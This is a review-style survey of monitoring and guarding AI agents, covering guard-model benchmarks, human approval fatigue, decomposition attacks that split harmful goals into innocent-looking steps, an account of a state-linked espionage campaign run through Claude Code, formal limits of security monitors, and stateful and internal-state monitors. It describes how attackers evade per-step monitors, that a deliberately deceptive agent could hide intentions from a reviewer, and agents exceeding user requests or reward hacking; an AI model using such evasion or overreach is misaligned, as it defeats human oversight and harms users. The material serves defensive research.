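Balance-GRPO mostly trades one kind of error for the other, since its overall accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO's. The trade was still worthwhile on AgentDojo, where guarded agents completed 90.7% of their tasks instead of 85.3% and the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points.

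### The cost in completed tasks

Zheng and colleagues then used StepGuard to check a working agent's actions before they ran, on three benchmarks. Like AgentDojo, AgentDyn tests prompt injection, but its tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some of the third-party instructions are helpful. In AgentHarm, the users themselves make harmful requests, and a separate score measures how well the agent completes harmless tasks.

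| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score (no guard → StepGuard) | Harmless tasks completed (no guard → StepGuard) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8% → 3.4% | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The abstract reports a 77.3% reduction in mean attack success, with a 2.8-point drop in task completion. These figures are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn and exclude AgentHarm, where task completion fell by 18 points. On AgentDyn, the more realistic of the two, StepGuard stopped just over half of the attacks that would have succeeded, and task completion fell by 6.6 points. A low harm score alone is weak evidence of a guard's quality. ShieldAgent-THU reduced the harm score on AgentHarm to 1.3%, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks.

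The guard's false alarms show why tasks fail. Zheng and colleagues examined 307 of them by hand and found that 44% involved harmless uses of sensitive tools and 26% involved suspicious content that the agent had handled safely. The training examples were designed to prevent both mistakes but only reduced them.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Ending the run at every refusal would wrongly stop more than half of such tasks, whereas an agent that receives feedback can usually continue after one retry.

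Anthropic keeps the rate this low with a second stage. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the classifier then reasons about each flagged call before deciding. The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

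### Safe text and unsafe tool calls

Checking what a model writes takes less work than building a guard for its tool calls, but a model that writes acceptable answers may still act unsafely. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared written answers with tool calls in four models. GPT-5.3 had fewer written answers below the pass mark than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but it made unsafe calls in more of the 400 scenarios with tools (16.8% against 8.0%). Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for coding agents, is more likely to call tools of any kind. The comparison is loose because the written answers were also rated for qualities such as transparency and inclusivity, and few of them failed on safety.

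They then tested three kinds of check on all four models.

| Check | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| Of the model's text only | 8.1% |
| Of the tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
| Of the tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% |

Only the two methods that check tool calls differed significantly from no check. But the difference between checking text and checking calls was far from significant (p = 0.744), as was the extra benefit of revising the plan, so the experiment supports having some check more strongly than it supports any particular one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking text worked better, with 2.4% of runs unsafe compared with 6.8% when checking calls, because when this model refuses in words it usually doesn't call the tool either.

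The checks did not measurably reduce task completion, which stayed between 70% and 71% according to the results section, although a figure caption gives 34–38%. Even with the best check, about two-thirds of the unsafe runs still occurred.

### People as guards

A person who approves each action does the same job as a guard model, and the same choices arise about what to show, how often to ask and what to do after a refusal. The main difference is that a person's attention runs out. People reject 3% of single actions in Claude Code, but that doesn't prove their attention has run out, since most of those requests are routine.

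Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

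Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because none of their own files were at risk. That doesn't readily explain why they became less careful as the session went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different work.

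People can supervise agents much better when they see fewer prompts and a larger share of them matter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the seven, while an automated reviewer blocked 54%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved most of the excessive actions.

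Better prompts also help, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| User's restrictions and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
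| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The third prompt's advantage over the second could be due to chance, but both did far better than the short description. The more informative prompts also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, as a stricter guard model does. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes.

Many users avoid reviewing each action by switching the approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

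Anthropic interprets the move towards automatic approval more favourably. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, which suggests that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works for a coding mistake that the user can reverse, but it may come too late for a deleted database. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo the action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo.

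OpenAI reduces the number of decisions people must make in two stages. Its Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where most actions need no approval, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The reviewer received 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases, so three reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval.

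In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

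## Why harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan

A guard can judge every action correctly and still let a harmful plan through, if the harm comes only from the actions together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack in these terms. A user with a harmful goal h sends a series of requests q₁ to qₖ such that

- the requests together achieve h, and
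- no single request achieves h.

The definition treats harm as all or nothing. A request that takes the user most of the way to h counts as harmless, just like one that contributes almost nothing. A judge of real requests will sometimes have more information than the definition suggests.

### Why approving each step does not approve the plan

The argument has three premises:

1. The judge sees one step at a time and decides from that step alone.
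2. The harm lies in the combination of steps.
3. Each step also has innocent uses, so a judge that serves ordinary users will approve it.

If all three conditions hold, the judge approves the whole plan without making a mistake on any step, so a judge that was more accurate on single steps would approve it too.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest case. Suppose capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f, and nothing else does. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but one of each can reach it together. This could not happen if every capability had a single prerequisite, because one of the two agents could then reach alone anything they could reach together. Spera illustrates this with a harmless example, a trip to Paris, where the system can issue an itinerary only after booking both the flight and the hotel.

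Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old and that the counterexample is deliberately minimal. Spera also has an interest in the problem, because a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. The paper's count of real cases is more informative. Of 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. Combining results is therefore a normal part of useful work, and a monitor can't treat it as suspicious in itself.

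The developer decides whether the judge sees only one step. Claude Code's classifier, for example, can compare steps within a session, but it presumably can't compare them with requests the same person sent to another company's model.

Pramod and colleagues found that in many of the harmful trajectories in their benchmark, the agent did something concretely harmful well before the request that completed the goal. A judge that reviews single actions has a chance of stopping these earlier harmful actions.

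The claim about innocent uses has some experimental support. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) screened 491 synthetic programming tasks that two commercial models had refused outright. For 262 of them, answers to separate, individually acceptable requests were enough to complete the task. The researchers then generated harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality and used tests to confirm that the answers did the same job. The final set has 91 tasks, 365 pieces and 11,393 harmless requests, with at least ten requests for every piece.

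So the same piece can serve an innocent purpose, and the wording of a request may not reveal the user's purpose. The experiment gives little evidence of how often real people ask for these pieces, because language models wrote the requests and the researchers kept only tasks with enough harmless alternatives.

The risk of a step, like its value in training, depends on the policy that continues from there. After the first piece, the chance of reaching h may be close to zero if a curious student continues and close to one if an attacker does. Both make the same request, so the judge has to estimate that chance without knowing the policy.

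### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to the company, the attackers presented the work as "small, seemingly innocent tasks", each of which looked legitimate in isolation.

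The attackers also misled the model about the purpose of the work, so it is hard to tell how much splitting it up contributed by itself. Anthropic reports that the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, which suggests that the pattern was more revealing than any one request. This is the company's account of its own product, and a single case can't show how common such attacks are. Campaigns that nobody noticed would not appear in such a report.

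### Prompt injection, reward hacking and accumulating harm

A guard can detect a prompt injection by comparing a single action with the user's request, because the user is usually innocent and did not ask for the harmful action. This check does not catch a decomposition attack, in which the user asks for the harmful task one piece at a time, so each action matches the request.

In multi-step reward hacking, the agent also takes steps that look harmless, but the plan comes from its training and not from the user.

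Small harms from many similar acts can also add up. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of nudging people towards an opinion. One person who does this has a limited effect, but a model that does it in a very large number of conversations could affect a whole society.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases each victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, yet together they leave a thousand victims in agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible.

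That conclusion also applies to decomposition, but the practical problem is different. The torturers' acts are interchangeable, so stopping one changes almost nothing, and an overseer has to limit the total. The pieces of a decomposed task differ from one another, and if each is necessary, an overseer can stop the plan by withholding any one of them. But many people may have an innocent reason to ask for that piece, while nobody has one for pressing the torturers' button.

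### Permission that depends on the past

Computer security faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a financial industry rule that bars an analyst who has seen one company's confidential files from advising its competitor. The system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same class. Once an analyst opens one company's file, the system blocks the files of every other company in that class.

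Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst can open any of them. After opening A's file, the analyst can still open the bank's file but not B's. If the analyst had opened B's file first, A's would be closed instead. The system has to record which files each analyst has opened, because either oil company's file is allowed on its own and a judge that considered only the current request would have no grounds for refusing it.

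Two analysts can get around the wall together. One reads A's file and copies the information into the bank's file. The other, who works on B and the bank, reads it there. Each has opened only permitted files. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid analysts to write to one company's files if they can read confidential files about another. This prevents the leak but restricts analysts considerably, since one who has opened both A's file and the bank's can no longer write to either. The policy also requires at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class.

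The Chinese Wall is easier to enforce than a rule against decomposition for two reasons. The competing companies are known in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of harmful combinations. The policy also covers only information that the analyst obtained through the system, not what the analyst already knew or heard from a colleague.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a general limit on what monitors can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before it breaks a rule. One simple rule they can enforce is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first state, it permits everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and permits everything except sending. The rule allows both reading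 and sending, but not sending after reading.

Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, rules that some bad thing never happens. Any rule they enforce must meet three conditions:

- It is possible to tell whether a run breaks the rule without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
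- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The rule "Never buy a ticket before the user confirms" meets all three. A rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for does not, because the delivery could always come later. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, a follow-up, analyses more powerful monitors that can also suppress a step or insert one of their own.

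A rule against completing a harmful goal can be a safety property if the goal is completed within the trajectory. The step that supplies the last piece then breaks the rule, and a monitor could allow all the earlier steps and refuse that one. But the monitor has to observe the pieces and recognise what they add up to, and it can fail at either.

Observing the requests fails to reveal a harmful plan if the user combines the answers somewhere else. Sun and colleagues prove that the same record of requests can then come from one person who collects all the pieces or from several people who each want one. No amount of computation on that record can distinguish the two cases.

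There are also limits to how well a monitor can recognise dangerous programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. If memory and running time are bounded, an algorithm can answer the question, but doing so is intractable in the worst case. Because these results concern all possible agents and programs, they don't rule out a monitor that recognises many dangerous programs and refuses whatever it cannot analyse.

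A standard solution is to enforce a stricter rule than necessary. This also enforces the original rule, but Schneider points out that it stops acceptable runs too, and the strictest rule permits no runs at all. The rule about files and messages is usually meant to keep a file's contents from leaking, and it is already too strict for that purpose. The contents leak only if different contents would have led to different messages. Checking this requires comparing runs, which a monitor of this kind can't do, so it has to ban all messages after the file is read. For example, a program that has opened a recipe can't send a birthday greeting afterward.

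Schneider also shows that several monitors on the same run can together enforce all their rules. This is compatible with Spera's result about safe parts, because Schneider's monitors all apply to one run, whereas Spera's agents pass their checks separately, before anyone combines them.

### What the monitor has to remember

Schneider's monitors can keep a full history. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied which rules a monitor can still enforce if it stores less. A monitor that records only which events have occurred, and not their order, can enforce the Chinese Wall, which depends only on which files the analyst has opened. It can also enforce a rule that classifies programs by what they do. For instance, once a program has connected to the network, it counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

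Such a monitor can't enforce every rule about order. Fong's proof uses abstract events, but an office example has the same structure. Suppose Ann and Ben each edit a document and then each approve it, and they must approve in the order they edited. After both edits, the monitor's memory records only that both have edited, not who edited first. If it lets Ann approve first when she edited first, it will also let her approve first when Ben edited first, which breaks the rule.

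A monitor that remembers only the set of past events can't count repeats either. Buying the same ticket a second time doesn't change the set, so a monitor that allows the second purchase will also allow the hundredth. In the table, monitors can't enforce the rules in the rows below theirs. The row with counts is an added illustration.

| What the monitor remembers | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|
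| Nothing | Never buy a ticket for more than $500 |
| Which events have occurred | Never send a message after reading a file |
| How often each event has occurred | Never buy more than three tickets |
| Every event in order | Whoever edited last must approve second |

A judge that sees only the current step is in the top row. A monitor can often limit harm from many similar acts with just a counter or a running total, without identifying what the acts are for. Harm from decomposition is harder to limit because the monitor has to keep enough of each earlier request to work out what the requests could achieve together.

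The results also depend on what counts as an event. Fong points out that if every event includes its position in the sequence, a set of events contains the full order, and the simpler monitor can enforce everything the stronger one can. A developer's choice of what to record about each step therefore partly determines which rules the monitor can enforce.

### The cost to harmless users

Most people who ask for something that could be part of a harmful plan have no such plan. If 100,000 people ask and ten of them are attackers, refusing everyone stops the ten but also turns away the other 99,990.

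In its constitution, Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, as if it were setting a policy. The model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, because the harm would be so severe. It can help with others even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. Anthropic suggests that this way of thinking can also help when users split a harmful task into pieces. It probably helps most when one piece is both rare and dangerous, because if every piece is common and useful, the model would judge each one acceptable.

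Sun and colleagues calculated how many harmless requests a service would have to refuse in order to stop their 91 tasks. Withholding one necessary piece is enough to stop a task, but a service that can't tell the attacker's request from the others has to refuse everyone who asks for that piece. Even if it always chooses the piece with the fewest harmless requests, stopping all 91 tasks means refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. Stopping a quarter of the tasks means refusing 2.2%, still above the 1% that Sun and colleagues set as the acceptable limit.

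These percentages depend on how many harmless requests the researchers generated for each piece, so they don't predict what share of harmless requests a real service would refuse. They also apply only to requests for those pieces. If such requests made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, refusing 17.5% of them would affect fewer than 0.2% of all harmless requests. A company might accept that average, but the refusals would all affect people with a legitimate need for those pieces.

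A monitor that looks for combinations of requests can refuse fewer people if it knows more about what each of them asked before, but this means watching them more closely. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance. They also treat false alarms as an ethical question, since each one can interrupt a harmless conversation or send it to a human reviewer.

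## How well monitors that remember earlier steps work

A monitor can recognise a harmful combination of steps only if it keeps some record of them. A stateful monitor like this might reread the whole conversation before each judgement, store a user's most suspicious requests, or work from summaries. In tests on recorded conversations, memory helped monitors detect harmful plans, but it also made them raise the alarm earlier, often before the agent had done any harm.

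### What a monitor sees, when it judges and what it scores

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view (how much of the trajectory it reads), its cadence (the messages at which it gives a judgement) and its score, here a suspicion rating from 1 to 10. The monitor raises a flag when a score first reaches a set threshold.

Their benchmark, from October 2026, compares 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are prompts for general language models. The other three use guard models: two run Llama Guard 4 with different sets of rules, and one runs Qwen3Guard. Four of the prompted monitors show the main differences between them.

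| Monitor | View | Cadence | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-message | The agent's current message | Every agent message | The agent's action |
| Intent | The whole history | Every message, including those from the user and tools | The combined purpose of the tasks |
| Action | The whole history | Every agent message | The agent's current action |
| Quotation | Quotations from the history | Every agent message | How suspicious the agent looks |

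The quotation monitor makes two model calls for each judgement. The first picks out at least five relevant quotations from the history. The second scores those quotations, with only the user's first message as added context.

### The harm window

Most evaluations measure whether a monitor flags a harmful trajectory, but not when. DecomposedHarm, the benchmark that supplied Pramod and colleagues' decompositions, gives full credit for any flag up to the request that makes the goal achievable. A monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would therefore get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

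Pramod and colleagues instead give each harmful trajectory a harm window. The window opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and closes when the agent executes the user's overall goal. They take this to be the first tool call at or after the message in which the agent commits to that goal. A monitor's first flag counts as well timed only if it falls inside the window.

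In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 68, it sends stolen financial data to the attacker, which completes the goal. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early by this definition, because an unsent draft has harmed nobody, and a flag at message 71 is too late to stop the transfer.

The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection. Prompt injection windows are shorter because the harm begins when the agent decides to follow the planted instruction, and the tool call comes next.

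### Detection with and without memory

The benchmark contains about 6,200 trajectories. They include 582 harmful decompositions, each in an easier and a harder version; 583 harmless tasks of the same form; and 2,828 trajectories with a planted instruction. The rest are conversations in which the agent refuses.

AUC and recall measure detection regardless of timing. For both, a trajectory's score is the highest score of any of its messages. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags, here at a threshold that allows a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

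The table gives the results with Gemma 4, an open Google model, as the monitor.

| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUC, injection | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-message | 0.90 | 78.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% |
| Intent | 0.96 | 95.6% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Quotation | 0.95 | 93.2% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

Reading the whole history reduced the share of missed decomposition attacks from 21.6% to 4.4%. The intent monitor's AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the current-message monitor's with all nine models that ran both.

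On prompt injection, the same memory helped only when the monitor scored the agent's actions. Every injection trajectory contains a planted instruction, and in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The intent monitor responded to the hostile text whether or not the agent followed it, and gave 63% of the harmless trajectories the top score. The action monitor had the same history but scored what the agent did in response to the instruction, and it made almost no such mistakes.

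Gemma 4 also wrote all the agents' messages in the decomposition trajectories and simulated the tools' outputs. It was given the user's goal, which might have left clues for the monitors. When Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful trajectories without revealing the goal, the intent monitor's AUC after eight messages hardly changed (0.881 compared with 0.885), so any such clues probably matter little. A more serious limitation is that the trajectories are fixed, so no attacker adapted to the monitors. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch people who are trying to avoid detection.

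### Can a judge of single steps see anything?

An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time. If every step of a harmful plan looked harmless, the monitor should do no better than guessing.

Many steps in this benchmark look suspicious on their own. A language model that labelled the harmful decompositions found at least one concretely harmful action in 1,059 of the 1,164 trajectories. In 60% of those, the first such action came before the agent committed to the final goal. A monitor can recognize that sending a phishing email is suspicious without seeing earlier steps. It also has many chances to catch the agent, because the easier trajectories average about 30 messages and a single high score is enough for a flag.

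Most of these trajectories therefore don't fit the argument that single-step judges are blind, which assumes that each step also has innocent uses.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used data closer to that assumption. They took technical questions in biology and cybersecurity that leading models answer, and had a model rewrite them as dangerous questions on the same topics, which safety-trained models refuse. They then split both kinds of question into smaller requests, and a guard model had to identify which requests came from the dangerous questions. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of only 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on a sample of the same data.

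The 0.60 and the 0.90 are not directly comparable, because the first is for single requests and the second is for whole trajectories, which offer many chances to notice something. The harmless examples also differ, since Brown and colleagues used requests on subjects similar to the dangerous ones, whereas the 2026 benchmark used ordinary tasks. For a plan whose pieces resemble normal technical work, 0.60 is probably the better guide to what a judge without memory can do.

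### Why most flags came early

The monitors that detected decomposition attacks well were much worse at timing their flags. With Gemma as the monitor and the most favourable threshold within the 10% limit, the best configuration was the quotation monitor, which placed its first flag inside the harm window in 49.5% of harmful trajectories. The best result with Qwen3.6, another open model, was 53.8%.

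A developer would have to choose the threshold in advance. When Pramod and colleagues set it using a separate tenth of the harmless trajectories, the quotation monitor's share fell to 37.8%. The table shows where the first flags occurred under this stricter test.

| Monitor | Too early | Inside the window | Too late | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-message | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
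| Intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotation | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The current-message monitor had better timing than two of the three monitors that remembered earlier steps, probably because suspicion can build up over a history before the agent does anything harmful. The action monitor's result is partly due to an unlucky threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of 13% instead of 10%. Over 500 random choices of the separate set, its share averaged 26%, still below the current-message monitor's 33%.

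The intent monitor's share is very low partly because it scores the user's messages as well as the agent's. It often flags a request one message before the agent agrees to it, when the window has not yet opened. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages would have raised its best share from 16.6% to 41.0%.

The researchers examined 21 of the remaining early flags to find out what triggered them. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message, searching for someone's login details or profiling a private individual. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labels had marked the harm too late. Only one was on a step with nothing harmful before it.

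Much of the timing problem comes from the labels, which a language model produced. A model from another company independently labelled 40 trajectories and chose the same message in 27. Opening the window four messages sooner would have raised the quotation monitor's best share from 49.5% to 63.3%.

An early flag on a real attack still prevents the harm, and late flags were rare for every monitor, so these results are better than the headline figure suggests for an overseer mainly concerned with irreversible actions. But an early flag gives a reviewer little evidence to judge by. Someone who trains office staff to recognise phishing might also ask for a draft phishing email, and a monitor that flags every such draft would interrupt that work.

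### Conversations in which the agent refused

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors react to what the agent does or to how bad the conversation sounds. They copied 548 harmful trajectories up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal. The agent in these copies never acts on the harm, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive.

At the threshold that kept false alarms on ordinary harmless tasks within 10%, the current-message monitor flagged 28% of the runs in which the agent refused, the action monitor 47% and the intent monitor 95%. The first two flagged the preparation before the refusal, as they did in the harmful originals, and almost never the refusal itself. The intent monitor also gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. That monitor is asked about the purpose of the tasks, and an agent that declines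 because the requests look like fraud seems to confirm that the purpose is bad.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. They don't help stop the agent, because it had already stopped, but they could help the provider find people who misuse the service, since the user did make the earlier requests. Either way, they take up reviewers' time and do not count toward the 10% limit.

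### Memory across a user's sessions

A monitor that rereads one conversation cannot see what the same person asked yesterday. Brown and colleagues designed a defence that keeps a small record for each user. It works as follows:

1. A guard model scores each request by itself.
2. The system stores the user's highest-scoring requests, up to 30 of them, from all sessions.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests together and decides whether the user looks harmful.
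4. If so, the system refuses the user's further requests.

Storing only the most suspicious requests keeps the record short enough for a model to read, however long the user's history. The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 when classifying single requests to 0.79 when classifying users. The AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Recognising a pattern in 30 requests seems to take more reasoning than the smaller Llama Guard is capable of.

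The guard also determines which requests enter the record, so if it gives a relevant request a low score, the larger model may never receive it. The researchers created artificial users for the experiment by drawing between 10 and 400 requests at random for each one, so the harmless users lacked the habits and long projects of real people. Brown and colleagues call the approach promising but report that decomposition attacks can still often get past it.

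Sun and colleagues point out that memory tied to an account is limited because a provider cannot always tell which accounts belong to the same person, and that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

Some monitors look for patterns across users. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related transcripts as they arrive and passes only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the group's transcripts together. When harmful cybersecurity tasks were spread over many accounts or conversations, it caught more of them than a comparable standard monitor did, and caught them earlier. It added negligible delay to most traffic. The system does not stop every such attack, and some attackers could still complete part of a task.

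### Summaries of summaries

Harm can also come from many similar actions taken together. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic looks for such cases among customers whose agents operate a computer. In their example, a user asks the model to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click isn't enough to tell which.

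Their system first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and the outcome. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating and cites specific interactions, so a human reviewer can check the conclusion against the original text.

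A conventional classifier reduces each interaction to a score, and a thousand low scores still look harmless when added up or averaged. A summary keeps the content, so the second stage can detect that a thousand individually harmless clicks all landed on advertisements. The system can also report harms that its instructions don't specifically mention, as it did when it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives.

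Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These are good figures for single summaries, but a report based on 300 of them would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. The company calls the reports on overall patterns highly reliable but gives no figures for them. Staff looked at the original interactions only after a report made them suspect a problem, so this process reveals little about what the system missed.

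The worst real misuse that Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam. There may have been little serious misuse, or the system may not have detected it. The method is also slower than a guard because its results lead to warnings and bans after human review. It can stop a click farm from continuing but can't block an individual click.

### Reading a monitor's internal states

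A monitor that has access to the whole history can still fail to use it. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, give the example of an agent that is asked to check an invoice and pays it instead. The supplier and the amount are correct, and no message sounds harmful. The payment is unsafe only because the user didn't ask for it.

To isolate this kind of judgement, they used pairs of trajectories with the same messages and final action. The trajectories differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls, which makes the call unsafe in one of them. None of the three open guard models tested gave the unsafe trajectory the higher score more often than chance.

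The information was still present inside the models. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. Jiao and Anderson looked for a direction in these numbers that separates safe from unsafe trajectories. The best direction ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly in the guards and 98% in general models. When they made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the signal seems to reflect the action and not just the altered text.

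They then built a monitor, TACIT, that reads this signal directly and writes no verdict. In its simplest form it computes

chance of harm = σ(u · x + c)

where x is the internal state after the model has read the trajectory, u and c are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay fixed. TACIT reads the internal states of its own model, not those of the agent, so it can monitor an agent whose internals are unavailable.

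The table gives macro-F1 scores averaged across six benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognising safe and unsafe trajectories.

| Monitor | Trained on part of each benchmark | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best open guard, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, simple version | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, best version | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The guard had the same training in both columns, so its score changes only because the test trajectories differ. TACIT has an advantage in the first column because it was trained on each benchmark's own labels. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its best version beats the guard by only 4.6 points, and with a different underlying model its simple version scored 58.3, below the guard. Internal states may contain the information a monitor needs, but a readout trained on one set of harms transfers only partly to another.

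TACIT's speed is a clearer benefit. Each verdict takes 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for the best guard and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which writes a longer answer. That would be fast enough to check an agent at every step. However, Jiao and Anderson tested only complete trajectories, so it's unclear whether the signal appears in time to stop an action. They also didn't test decomposition separately.

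### Cost, interrupted work and privacy

A monitor that rereads earlier messages has to process more tokens. Suppose a trajectory has 30 messages of 100 tokens each and the monitor judges every message. A monitor that reads only the current message processes 3,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole history each time processes 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 46,500. With 60 messages, the totals are 6,000 and 183,000, so doubling the length of the trajectory roughly quadruples the number of tokens the second monitor processes.

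Smaller models can offset some of this. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model used as an intent monitor reached an AUC of 0.94 on decomposition attacks. Asking the monitors for step-by-step reasoning was a poor use of money. They wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, while the AUC rose slightly with Gemma and fell slightly with Qwen3.6.

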